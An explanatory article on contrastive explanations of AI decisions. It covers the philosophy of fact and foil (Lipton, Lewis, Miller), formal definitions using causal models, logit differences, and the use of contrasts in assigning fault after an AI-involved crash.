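# Contrastive explanations of AI decisions: why a system did X rather than Y

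## What a contrastive question asks

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?". It explains one outcome by comparing it with a specific alternative that did not occur. Philosophers developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s. Since the late 2010s, it has also been taken up by some researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. They ask why a system produced one output instead of another that somebody had expected or wanted.

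Tim Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, illustrates the point with an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Suppose it labels a photograph "crow" and a user asks why. "It has a beak, feathers and wings" is a fair answer, since those features did count towards the label. But a user who asks "why crow rather than magpie?" already knows that the picture shows a bird. Magpies also have beaks, feathers and wings, so the same answer doesn't help this user. A useful answer would be that magpies have white patches in their plumage and the bird in the picture has none.

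The philosopher Peter Lipton gave the two parts of the question their usual names. The *fact* is what happened and needs explaining, here the label "crow". The *foil* is the specific alternative that did not happen, here "magpie". A *factual explanation* answers "why P?" by listing what contributed to P, without naming an alternative. A *contrastive explanation* answers "why P rather than Q?" by citing what made the difference between P and Q. Lipton's rule for identifying what made the difference is called the difference condition.

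Contrastive answers tend to be short because they leave out everything the fact and the foil have in common. They work best when the two are similar. Miller remarks that people are more likely to ask "why crow rather than magpie?" than "why crow rather than emu?". Crows and emus differ in so many ways that the second question hardly narrows down the answer.

### The foil that nobody states

In ordinary speech people seldom say what the foil is. The standard illustration, which the philosopher Alan Garfinkel used in *Forms of Explanation* (1981), concerns the American bank robber Willie Sutton. As *50 words for snow 7* (2017), a post on the philosophy blog Evolving Thoughts, retells Garfinkel's version, a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed instead of making an honest living, but Sutton explained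 why he robbed banks instead of, say, corner stores. The wording of the question fits both readings, and the reply answers only the second.

The exchange is almost certainly invented. Barbara Mikkelson reports on the fact-checking site Snopes that Sutton denied saying the line and credited it to "some enterprising reporter". In his memoir, Sutton gives another reason for robbing banks, one much closer to what the priest wanted to know. He enjoyed it, felt more alive inside a bank than anywhere else, and thought of the money as merely the chips in the game.

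Changing the emphasis in a question can have the same effect as changing the foil. Van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) gives the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?". With the stress on "apple", the speaker may want to know why Adam chose that fruit rather than another. With the stress on "eat", the speaker may be asking why Adam did not hand the apple back to Eve untouched. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the second question but a poor one to the first. Van Fraassen calls the set of relevant alternatives the *contrast-class*, and observes that speakers usually leave it out because the context makes it clear.

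A person questioning a piece of software may share no such context with it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research on how people explain things to one another, shows what goes wrong when the explainer picks the wrong foil. Someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, and the answer is that she was hot. That explains why she didn't leave the door shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. Like the beak in the crow example, being hot supports the fact and this second foil equally.

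An explanation system can't safely treat every bare "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?", because "not-P" covers every way P might have failed to happen. Miller, following Lipton, argues that answering that question would mean giving all the causes of P, which is the long list the questioner hoped to avoid. The system therefore has to ask the user for a foil or infer one, and experiments are needed to show how well anyone can infer it.

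Philosophers disagree about whether every why-question has a foil. Most of the writers Miller surveys hold that it does, stated or not. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber argue instead that some questions are about a plain fact, and that a good answer to them traces the unbroken chain of causes that led to it. People ask such questions when they are curious about how something fits into the world, and ask contrastive ones when something has surprised them. The dispute matters less for AI systems, because a user who demands an explanation of a particular decision has very often been surprised by it.

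### Three kinds of contrast

Van Bouwel and Weber also sorted contrastive questions by what is compared with what. Their scheme carries over to AI systems with little change.

| Kind | Form | An AI example | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-contrast (two properties) | Why is *a* P rather than Q? | Why did the classifier label this photograph "crow" rather than "magpie"? | A foil, which never happened |
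| O-contrast (two objects) | Why is *a* P while *b* is Q? | Why did the credit model turn down this applicant and approve her neighbour? | A surrogate, from another case |
| T-contrast (two times) | Why is *a* P now when it was Q before? | Why did the chatbot refuse a request today that it granted last month? | A surrogate, from an earlier time |

In a P-contrast, the alternative is hypothetical and incompatible with the fact. For example, the classifier gives each photograph only one label. The other two kinds compare the fact with something that actually happened. The neighbour did get the loan, and the model could have approved both applications. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski calls such an actual comparison event a *surrogate*. Many authors also call it a foil, but the distinction is useful because only a surrogate leaves a record that an investigator can examine.

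Which cause explains an event can depend on what the event is compared with. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year and not in other years, while the government's failure to build up food reserves may explain why it struck India and not other countries. Both were causes of the famine, and the two explanations are compatible.

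Lipton suggests that people who bring up a second case are usually asking about the first. Someone who asks why Smith fell ill and Jones did not mostly wants to know what would have been different had Smith stayed well. Nobody can observe that, so Jones serves as the nearest available substitute. Similarly, the rejected applicant mentions her neighbour because she wants to know what in her own file counted against her. The neighbour is a good substitute only so far as the two files are alike. If they differ in twenty respects, the comparison leaves twenty possible reasons for the rejection. With software there is often a better option, because an engineer who has kept a copy of the model can run it again on the applicant's own file with one entry changed.

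Miller restates the distinction using causal models. A *situation* is a pair (M, u), where M is the model and u is the input it receives. A question with a foil concerns a single situation, as in "Why did (M, u) yield P rather than Q?" A question with a surrogate concerns two, as in "Why did (M, u) yield P, but (M′, u′) yield Q?" The notation separates the model from the input, which a user tends to conflate. In the loan example, the model is the same and the inputs differ. In the chatbot example, even if the request is word for word the same, the developer may have replaced the model, the earlier part of the conversation may differ, or both. Anyone investigating the refusal has to establish which of these changed before looking for a cause. Miller adds that a surrogate need not have a different outcome. One can ask, for example, why two very different applicants were both refused.

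### How a model arrives at one output

Explaining a choice between two outputs requires some idea of how a model makes it. A typical neural-network classifier does not go straight from picture to label. It first computes a raw score for every label on its list, and this score is the *logit*. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. The *softmax function* turns them into probabilities that add up to one. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

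p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here z(i) is the logit of output i, and the sum runs over all the outputs. The classifier normally returns the label with the highest probability.

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces text one *token* at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word, and a model's vocabulary commonly contains tens of thousands of them or more. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each token in a chatbot's reply is therefore a fact, and every other token in the vocabulary is a possible foil.

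Some invented numbers show why the comparison of two logits is a natural measure for contrastive questions. Say that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a logit of 5, "Sydney" 3 and "Melbourne" 1, and ignore all other tokens. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. "Canberra" is 7.4 times as probable as "Sydney". Now raise the logit of "Melbourne" to 5. The probability of "Canberra" drops to 47 per cent and that of "Sydney" to 6 per cent, yet "Canberra" is still 7.4 times as probable as "Sydney". The reason is that the total cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

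p(P) / p(Q) = exp(z(P) − z(Q))

The *logit difference*, z(P) − z(Q), is the logit of the fact minus the logit of the foil. It depends only on the logits of the two outputs in the question, whereas the probability of the fact depends on the logits of every token in the vocabulary.

The explanations that engineers most often produce are *feature attributions*, which score each part of the input for its contribution to an output. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes one widely used class of these methods as assigning a single importance weight to each feature, such as a person's age or one pixel of an image. For the bird photograph, the result might be a map highlighting the beak and wings. Such a map usually concerns one output, the label "crow", which makes it a factual explanation.

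### Where the idea came from

For much of the twentieth century, the leading account of explanation held that to explain an event was to deduce it from laws of nature and starting conditions. On that account, it doesn't matter who is asking or what they expected. The contrastive view came partly out of the study of language. Fred Dretske published "Contrastive Statements" in 1972 and later examined how stressing different words changes a causal claim. Van Fraassen brought contrast into the theory of explanation in 1980, crediting Garfinkel, Jon Dorling and above all an unpublished manuscript that Bengt Hansson had circulated in 1974. Garfinkel's own book appeared in 1981. In *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, Hitchcock found the literature descending from Dretske and the literature descending from van Fraassen "almost entirely disjoint".

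Meanwhile, AI researchers had run into the same question in practice. In the 1970s, a Stanford group developed MYCIN, a program that used several hundred if-then rules to advise doctors on bacterial infections. Its builders thought it would have to explain its actions, and Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts are more likely to accept such a program if it can. Users could ask MYCIN questions such as "Why didn't you do X?", which explicitly names a foil.

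The mechanism was simple, at least in EMYCIN, the general-purpose version of the system. According to *Explanation*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, such a program can answer a "why" question by finding the rules that lead to the conclusion and reporting those whose conditions held. For a "why not" question, it finds the rules that would have led to the missing conclusion and reports the first condition that failed. A doctor learns what that conclusion lacked, but the answer does not compare it with the program's actual recommendation, so it is only half of a contrastive explanation.

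Later studies suggested that the demand was real. Miller cites work by Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who found that users of context-aware applications (software that adapts to its user's surroundings) often asked "why not?", and a study of a virtual aviation pilot whose users particularly wanted information about contrast cases. Yet the philosophy and psychology of explanation had little influence on the people building these tools. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, reviewed the reading list of a workshop on the subject. Of the 17 papers they judged to be on topic, 11 cited no social-science research on explanation, and only one based its method on such research. The sample is very small, and they call it only illustrative, but researchers in the field had compiled the list themselves.

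In an influential survey, Miller reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four lessons for AI. People ask why something happened rather than some alternative, called the foil. They expect one or two selected causes, and their selection is biased. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They treat explaining as a social exchange, in which the explainer takes account of what the other person already believes. Miller considers the point about foils perhaps the most important. The evidence for it comes from people explaining things to each other, so applying it to software is an argument by analogy, though a reasonable one.

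Miller also argued that most systems that did accept contrastive questions never worked out the difference between the two cases. If a user asked why the answer was "crow" rather than "magpie", such a system would give a full account of each and leave the user to compare them.

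## What counts as an answer

Naming the fact and the foil makes a question clear, but it does not determine which of the fact's many causes answer it. Philosophers have proposed four main rules for selecting those causes, and three examples show where the rules lead to different answers.

In 1979, the philosopher David Lewis visited Monash University in Melbourne. He went there rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him and, we may suppose, Oxford did not. Peter Lipton varied the story so that both universities invite Lewis, who can accept only one invitation. Monash's invitation is still one of the causes of his visit, but it no longer explains why he goes there rather than to Oxford.

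In the remaining example, Smith contracted paresis, a brain disease that a small minority of people with untreated syphilis develop, and Jones did not. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones fell ill if Jones did not have syphilis, but not if both men had it. Unlike the two journeys, the two illnesses are compatible, since both men could have contracted paresis.

### Two halves, or one half and a consequence

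Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that contrastive questions are ordinary questions about compound facts. As Miller summarises the argument, someone who asks "why P rather than Q?" already assumes that P is true and Q is false, so the question is equivalent to "why P and not Q?". On this view, to explain why Lewis went to Monash rather than Oxford, one explains why he went to Monash and why he did not go to Oxford.

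This works well for Smith and Jones. Smith fell ill because he had syphilis, and Jones stayed well because he didn't. If both had it, the account correctly leaves Jones's good health unexplained. Likewise, if both universities invite Lewis, the invitation from Monash doesn't explain why he didn't go to Oxford.

Temple's rule requires too much in the simplest case. A full explanation of why Lewis went to Monash would have to cover why he travelled at all that year. The invitation may not explain that, but it is a good answer to why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton made the same point with a trip to the theatre, an example that *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) examines at length. Lipton's taste for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*. It may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went out that evening.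 If a good answer to the contrastive question can fail to answer the plain one, then a contrastive explanation does not have to answer the plain question.

John Carroll, who defends a view like Temple's, replied that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. That is hard to accept, because a preference only ranks the options, and a person who hates new plays but hates old ones even more has the same preference as Lipton. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers 2018) gives a starker example. A man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand says that putting his hand in a fire would hurt more. This explains why he chose the knife over the fire, but not why he is stabbing himself.

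The exclusion model explains P and then answers the second half of Temple's question by adding that P ruled out Q. On this model, Lewis went to Monash because it invited him, and he could not be in Oxford at the same time. Lipton rejects the model for two reasons. First, P does not always rule out Q. Smith's paresis, for example, did not protect Jones from the disease. Second, where P does rule out Q, the model makes the choice of foil irrelevant, because whatever explains P then explains it against every incompatible alternative. If both universities invite Lewis, the model wrongly counts Monash's invitation as the answer to why he went there rather than to Oxford, because the invitation still explains his trip and the trip still rules out Oxford.

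### Lewis's test: would it also have caused the foil?

In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which is enormous. The causes of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, each with causes of its own. Nobody can recite all of it, so people need ways to indicate which part they want. One way is to ask why P happened "rather than Q", which limits the question to those parts of P's history that would have been missing from Q's, had Q happened instead.

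His own example was why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. The invitation from Monash passes the test because it presumably would have played no part in his going to any of the other places. His liking for good friends, good philosophy, cool weather and plenty of trains fails because, although it helped bring him to Melbourne, it would equally have helped bring him to the others.

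This test makes the answer depend on the foil, unlike the exclusion model. Lipton illustrates this advantage with a race held at high altitude. If the winner, Johnson, runs unusually well in thin air, the altitude may explain why he beat Christie, but it does not explain why he beat Williams if Williams is also a high-altitude specialist.

The test nevertheless accepts too many answers. Suppose again that both universities invited Lewis. If he had gone to Oxford, Monash's letter would not have been among the causes, so it passes the test even though it doesn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. The two patients raise the same problem. Smith's syphilis could never have caused paresis in Jones, so it passes even if Jones also had syphilis. When the fact and the foil concern separate people or places, almost every cause of the fact will pass.

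An obvious repair, comparing kinds of cause instead of particular causes, makes the test reject too much. Monash's letter now counts as an answer only if *an invitation* would not have helped to bring Lewis to Oxford. If he goes only where he is invited, it would have helped, so the repaired test correctly rejects the letter when both universities wrote to him. But it also wrongly rejects the letter when only Monash wrote, because he would still have needed an invitation to go to Oxford.

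Lewis held that nobody can explain why a chance process produced one outcome rather than another, because the history leading up to either would have been the same. One can still explain how the outcome came about. Suppose a language model gives "Canberra" a probability of 87 per cent and "Sydney" 12 per cent, as in the earlier example, and the random choice of token produces "Sydney". Nothing in the model's computation then explains why "Sydney" came out rather than "Canberra". Strictly speaking, software generates its random numbers by a fixed procedure, so the starting value of that procedure made the difference, but the user learns nothing about the model from this. An engineer can still usefully ask why the model gave "Sydney" 12 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

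### Lipton's difference condition

Lipton's remedy was to compare what did happen in the two cases. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) quotes his 1990 wording of the difference condition, which requires an answer to cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q". This means that something helped to bring about P, and the history of not-Q contains no "corresponding event". The condition refers to not-Q because Q never happened and so has no actual history. Lewis's failure to go to Oxford does have a history, which contains no invitation from Oxford.

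Lipton models his approach on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic behind a controlled experiment. If two cases share every plausible cause except one, and the effect occurs only where that one is present, Mill infers that it is a cause. Lipton instead starts from the different outcomes and looks for an earlier difference that accounts for them.

This gives the right result in each example. Monash's letter explains the choice only if Oxford did not send one, and Smith's syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones did not have it. The table shows whether each rule counts the letter or the syphilis as a sufficient answer.

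| Rule | Only Monash invites | Both invite | Only Smith has syphilis | Both have syphilis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain P and explain not-Q | Not by itself | No | Yes | No |
| Explain P, which excluded Q | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A cause of P that would not have caused Q | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An actual difference between the histories | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| *Intuitive verdict* | *Yes* | *No* | *Yes* | *No* |

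Lipton also offers an explanation of why people use foils. People who ask "why P?" often want to know how the past would have differed if P had not happened. That question is too vague to answer, because Johnson, for example, could have lost the race in countless ways. Specifying that he lost to Christie narrows them down. Comparing Smith with Jones also holds fixed everything the two men have in common, including things the questioner doesn't know about.

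Contrastive explanations can help people fix problems. Suppose a car is belching black smoke and its owner receives a complete scientific explanation of the smoke. Many of the causes listed will also help make the car run, and removing one of those might stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to identify something worth fixing.

### What the difference condition leaves open

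Lipton conceded that his account was "clearly too simple as it stands". He had no general rule for identifying which absence is the "corresponding" one, though people see it at once. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that does not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton also did not decide whether mere absence is enough, or whether the missing event must be one that would have helped to cause the foil. If Lewis would have turned Oxford down anyway, it is unclear how much the missing invitation explains.

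Real cases also contain many differences. A rejected loan applicant may have a lower income, a shorter credit history and a steadier job than a neighbour whose loan was approved. The income and credit history counted against the applicant, while the job counted in their favour. The condition does not determine whether a good answer should cite one of these differences, both of those that counted against the applicant, or all three.

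The condition is also harder to apply when there aren't two actual cases to compare, as with the question people most often put to an AI system. Suppose we ask why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell. The rise in temperature made the difference, but there is only one thermometer, and no second case in which the temperature didn't rise. Likewise, a classifier that labels a photograph "crow" rather than "magpie" has processed one photograph and produced one label. Lavelle and colleagues point out that somebody then has to construct a history for the foil, which means deciding where it branches off from what really happened. In their example, Clover leaves the milk out and it goes sour. She would have put it away had the telephone not rung with exciting news, so the imagined history can branch where the telephone rings or where she leaves the milk out. Lipton thought that adding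 a counterfactual element to his condition would help, which would bring it closer to Lewis's, but he did not work this out.

Lavelle and colleagues also found that the condition, read literally, excludes a very common type of answer. It requires something present in the history of the fact and missing from that of the foil. But when a houseplant dies because Daisy did not water it, the watering is missing from the history of the fact. "The bird has no white patches" is an answer of the same type. The researchers amend the condition to allow a difference in either direction, because anyone can swap the fact and the foil. If a strong swimmer dived in to save someone because he was confident in the water, then his companion stayed on the beach because he lacked that confidence.

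Once absences count, there can be too many of them, since nobody else in the world watered Daisy's plant either. The foil limits which ones are relevant. The alternative people have in mind is a living plant that Daisy looked after as usual, not one that a stranger came in to water. To check whether an absence explains an outcome, the three philosophers use a test called *difference closure*, in which they make the history of the fact like that of the foil and see whether the foil follows. If the plant had a fungal disease that would have killed it even with watering, the explanation fails.

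### Can one do without contrasts?

Others besides Temple have tried to explain contrasts in terms of something simpler. David-Hillel Ruben proposed in 1987 that "P rather than Q" means that P happened and "eclipsed" Q, roughly in the sense of preventing it. Michael Strevens requires a causal explanation of P together with a model of the most likely way for Q to have come about. Both proposals assume, as Temple's does, that explaining P is part of explaining P rather than Q, and Lipton's theatre example counts against all three.

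Christopher Hitchcock's version avoids this problem. On his view, to explain P rather than Q is to explain P while assuming that one of the two was going to happen. Given that Lipton was going to see either *Jumpers* or *Candide*, his taste in plays does explain why he saw *Jumpers*. In 2011 Gijsbers thought that a theory which needed this extra assumption had failed to reduce contrastive explanations to plain ones, but by 2018 he accepted it as a workable way to analyse them. On this analysis, a contrastive explanation is the part of the full explanation of P that contains only the factors that separate P from Q.

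The opposite objection is that some questions have no foil. Paul Humphreys argued, and Paul Markwick later agreed, that someone can ask why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it was green rather than red. A defender of contrasts can reply that the foil is every other colour. If the questioner denies having any alternative in mind, Khalifa's *Contrastive explanations as social accounts* treats the question as a limiting case, "why P rather than not-P?". On this account, the question arises only if something in a community's accepted or disputed theories suggests a reasonable way in which P might not have happened. Ruben had already dismissed this sort of rewording as "a tedious pleonasm", since "P rather than not-P" means no more than "P".

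Gijsbers grants Ruben's point but argues that if no alternative is excluded, only the complete list of causes will answer the question, and nobody ever gives one. He borrows an example in which an office worker sees a colleague, Peter, fall past a third-floor window. Peter's fall past the fifth floor a second earlier, together with the laws of motion, guarantees the event, but learning this leaves the observer as baffled as before. The observer wants to know why Peter is outside the building rather than safely inside it. Even that question has no complete answer, because everything that led Peter to be there also made a difference. Gijsbers concludes that the two camps disagree only about what deserves to be called an explanation.

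This seems right, and it makes the theoretical dispute less pressing for AI systems than it looks. An engineer with access to a neural network can record every number it computes in producing an output. That record is closer to a full explanation than anything available for a human decision, but almost nobody could use it. Someone still has to choose which part of it to give as the explanation, and naming a foil is one way to do that.

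Gijsbers also argues that the question about Smith and Jones really asks for two explanations, one of why Smith fell ill rather than staying well and one of why Jones stayed well rather than falling ill. The explanations are connected because both rely on the same generalisation about syphilis. Petri Ylikoski similarly treats comparisons between two actual cases as a separate kind of question. If Gijsbers and Ylikoski are right, Temple's rule succeeds with the two patients because there are two things to explain, and it fails with Monash because there is only one. However, most people with syphilis never develop paresis, so on some theories Smith's infection does not explain his illness, although Jones's lack of infection does explain his health.

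Gijsbers adds that the answer needs a contrast, just as the question does. "Because he was hungry" explains why Adam ate the apple rather than leaving it if it means he was hungry rather than full. The same answer explains why Adam rather than somebody else ate the apple only if it means that Adam rather than the other person was hungry. A complete answer therefore takes the form "P rather than Q, because C rather than D".

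### A definition a program could use

Miller's formal definition has this double structure, since the causes it identifies come in pairs. It uses *structural causal models*, in which equations specify how some variables depend on others. The values of the *exogenous* variables come from outside the model, and the equations determine the values of the *endogenous* ones. As before, a model M with an input u forms a situation, (M, u). The expression (M, u) ⊨ P means that P is true in that situation, and (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′]P means that P would be true if we set X to x′ and left the other equations unchanged.

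Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define an *actual cause*, meaning a cause of a particular event as opposed to a general tendency. Miller adopts a simplified version that Halpern published in 2015. X = x is an actual cause of P in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ P. The cause and the event both occurred.
- **AC2:** For some set of variables W, with actual values w, and some other value x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬P. If X had been different while W stayed as it was, P would not have occurred.
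- **AC3:** X is minimal. No part of X = x meets the other two conditions by itself.

An actual cause can involve several variables at once. Miller imagines a program that checks a classifier's labels for pictures of insects and spiders against labels added by people. A picture passes if the labels match or if either is missing or unknown. One picture shows a spider with only seven legs, and it passes because the classifier cannot identify the spider and nobody has labelled it. Correcting the leg count alone would not make the picture fail, and neither would adding a human label alone. It would fail only if both changed and the resulting labels clashed. The leg count and the missing label are therefore an actual cause together, and each is a *partial cause*.

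A contrastive cause of "P rather than Q" is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. It gives the value that X really had and the value that would have counted towards the foil. Miller sets five conditions:

- **CC1:** X = x is a partial cause of P in (M, u).
- **CC2:** (M, u) ⊨ ¬Q. The foil did not occur.
- **CC3:** There are variables W and values w such that X = y is a partial cause of Q in the altered situation (M with W ← w, u). In other words, the model allows some hypothetical case in which X = y helps to bring about the foil.
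- **CC4:** (X = x) ∩ (X = y) = ∅. The two halves of the pair have nothing in common. This is Lipton's difference condition.
- **CC5:** X is maximal. Nothing more could be added to it without breaking one of the other conditions.

Because X is the same variable in both halves, the definition also specifies what "corresponds" to what. For example, the leg count of the fact corresponds to the leg count of the foil. This resolves one of Lipton's difficulties, but it assumes that somebody has already chosen the right variables.

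Miller's worked example is a toy classifier that identifies small creatures from five features. It outputs "Unknown" if the features match none of the rows below.

| Output | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

Suppose it says "Bee". Each of the five features is an actual cause of that output, because changing any one of them would produce something other than "Bee". A factual explanation could therefore list all five. Now ask why it said "Bee" rather than "Fly". Six legs did help to produce "Bee", but a fly would need six legs too, so no pair of different values exists and CC4 removes the legs. The number of eyes and their type drop out for the same reason. Two pairs remain:

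⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ and ⟨four wings, two wings⟩

Miller proves that if we take all the contrastive causes, or as many as are consistent with one another, and set each variable to the second value in its pair, the model will produce the foil and not the fact. For example, if we remove the bee's stinger and two of its wings, the classifier outputs "Fly". The theorem guarantees this only for the whole set of changes. Changing the wings alone yields "Unknown", because a creature with a stinger and two wings matches no row. Miller says elsewhere that "it has four wings instead of two" is a perfectly satisfactory answer for someone who knows only the number of wings. That answer is true, but it doesn't tell the person everything that would have to change.

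The theorem shows that the definition meets a requirement the philosopher Germund Hesslow set for explanations. Hesslow's example was a barn that burned down after someone dropped a cigarette in the hay. The cigarette explains the fire because this barn would not have burned without it, and other barns would have burned if someone had dropped a cigarette in their hay. Oxygen does not explain the fire, because other barns are full of it and do not burn. The theorem does not prove that the definition is correct, and Miller doubts that anyone could.

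Another of Miller's theorems connects to Hitchcock's view. If we assume that P and Q are the only possible outcomes, the ordinary causes of P involve only the variables that appear in the contrast. For the toy classifier, these are the stinger and the wings.

Miller gives a separate definition for comparisons with a surrogate. An earlier draft, Miller (2018), calls a question with a foil "alternative" and a question with a surrogate "congruent", while the version published in 2021 calls them "counterfactual" and "bi-factual". The bi-factual definition is simpler because both events happened, so nobody has to invent a case in which the foil occurs. If the classifier labels one picture "Bee" and another "Fly", comparing them yields the same two pairs as before.

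The bi-factual definition also covers two different models, so it suits questions about software updates. Now let P, Q and R be numerical variables. Suppose an old model sets R to the larger of P and Q, its replacement sets R to P, and both happen to give the same final output. If a user asks why the output did not change despite the update, the answer should cite the new rule for R, not a difference in input values.

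Miller distinguishes explanations from causes because an explanation should tell people something they did not know. He represents a person's knowledge as the set of situations they consider possible. A pair explains the contrast only if it is a contrastive cause and the person was unsure about it beforehand. In the earlier example, the classifier labelled a spider with seven legs "Unknown". A factual explanation is that the spider has seven legs. The contrastive explanation of "Unknown" rather than "Spider" is the pair ⟨seven legs, eight legs⟩. From this pair, the user also learns that the classifier would have needed eight legs to choose "Spider".

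All this assumes that the explainer knows the complete causal model. For the toy classifier, that model is the table. It need not describe what makes a real bee a bee, because the classifier's decision depends on the features it uses. But a neural network that works from pixels has no variables labelled "stinger" or "wings". Someone has to find out which quantities inside it, if any, play those roles, and the definition doesn't help with that. The definition also requires a feasible foil. If a user asks why the classifier said "Bee" rather than "Wasp", the explainer should reply that no contrastive cause exists, because "Wasp" is not one of the classifier's possible outputs.

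Miller knew of only one earlier general computational model of contrastive explanation, which Alex Kean published in 1998 and based on propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". More recently, in *Why this and not that?* (2025), Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues define several versions of the question "why P but not Q?" in propositional logic and work out how hard each is to compute. Under their definitions, an answer gives causes for both sides and compares them explicitly. In *Can You Tell the Difference?* (2026), Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues do something similar for description logics, which are formal languages for writing down what is known about a field, such as which symptoms belong to which disease, so that a program can draw conclusions from it. They ask why one individual falls under a concept when another does not, for example why the stored facts imply that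 one patient is at high risk but not that another is. This is a question with a surrogate, and the answer sets out what the two individuals have in common as well as where they differ.

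## Why finding fault requires a contrast

After an accident involving an AI system, people usually want to know whose fault it was. A list of causes cannot tell them this on its own, however long it is. The argument has four steps:

1. People are at fault when they fall short of what they should have done. To find fault is therefore to compare what someone did with what that person should have done.
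2. This comparison supplies the foil. The question becomes why the person did X rather than the required Y.
3. A factual explanation lists causes of X without comparing X with anything. All of those causes may also be present in cases where nobody was at fault.
4. A factual explanation therefore cannot settle whether anyone was at fault.

The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré made a similar point in *Causation in the Law*, their study of how courts identify causes. In a passage that Lipton quotes in *Causation Outside the Law* (1992), they say that factors "present both in the case of disaster and of normal functioning" explain nothing, because they do not make the difference between the two.

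Some factual explanations seem enough to assign blame because we supply the foil ourselves. If we hear that a crash happened because the driver was drunk, we blame the driver at once because we already know that drivers should be sober. Few people could supply the foil on hearing that a car's software gave an object a 40 per cent chance of being a pedestrian. They don't know what figure a properly built system would have given, or what it should have done with that figure.

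Finding fault takes an extra step when an AI system is involved. A person who drives through a red light committed the faulty act themselves, but when a car's software fails to brake, nobody at the scene decided on that output. Someone has to find out why the software produced it rather than the right one, and then trace the difference back to something a person did or failed to do.

### One crash, three foils

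Suppose a car in self-driving mode kills a man who is pushing a handcart across a wet road at dusk. A supplier wrote the software that recognises objects, and a manufacturer built the car and put it on sale. The driver had agreed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car was travelling at 50 km/h and the man was visible from 35 metres away, but the software classified him and his cart as a parked trailer. The car did not brake, and the driver was reading a message.

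A factual explanation might mention the rain, the poor light, the car's speed, the place where the man crossed, the label "trailer" and the lack of braking. All of this could also be true of a crash that nobody could have prevented, such as one where the man stepped out from behind a van two metres in front of the car.

The table asks three contrastive questions about the crash and gives each an invented answer.

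| Fact | Foil | What made the difference | Party it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car drove on | The car braked | The supplier had trained the software on pictures in which almost nobody was pushing anything | The supplier |
| The manufacturer released the car in March | It delayed the release until the software worked | Tests had revealed the problem, but managers wanted to keep to the launch date | The manufacturer |
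| The driver read a message | The driver watched the road | The driver had come to trust the car and thought the message urgent | The driver |

All three answers can be true at once, and all three parties can be at fault. The answers leave out the rain and the dusk because these would have been the same if any of the three had done the right thing. Nothing in the crash itself singles out one of these foils. An investigator who examines only one will learn about only one party, and may wrongly conclude that the others were not at fault.

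The Indian famine discussed earlier, which Lipton took from Hart and Honoré, shows that some foils call for a cause that is nobody's fault. In their version, a peasant blames the drought, while the world food authority blames the government. Hart and Honoré thought that the two disagreed about what was normal. Lipton replies that the peasant and the authority have different foils in mind, since both causes would still explain the famine even if droughts and empty stores were common. A minister who explains only why the famine came this year can truthfully cite the drought, which is nobody's fault, and leave out the government.

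### What would have happened otherwise

A defendant is liable for negligence only if their breach of duty caused the harm. As Open Casebook's *Causation* puts it, there is no tort of "attempted negligence". A motorist who speeds past a pedestrian light without hitting anyone is not liable for an accident that a careful driver has there a few minutes later.

Courts in the English-speaking world usually begin with the but-for test, which is whether the victim would have been harmed "as she was" but for the defendant's action (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation in the Law*). Teng (2026) argues in *Loss Counterfactuals* that we cannot simply delete the action, because something always has to take its place. If we "remove" a driver's speeding, we imagine the driver going more slowly, although the driver might instead have taken a plane.

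Schaffer (2011) argues in *Contrastive Causation in the Law* that the law already specifies both contrasts: lawful conduct in place of the breach, and a better outcome for the victim in place of the harm. He suggests a more explicit version of the test for causation: "if the defendant had acted lawfully, the plaintiff would have met a better fate." The cause and the effect each have a foil, as in the formula "P rather than Q, because C rather than D".

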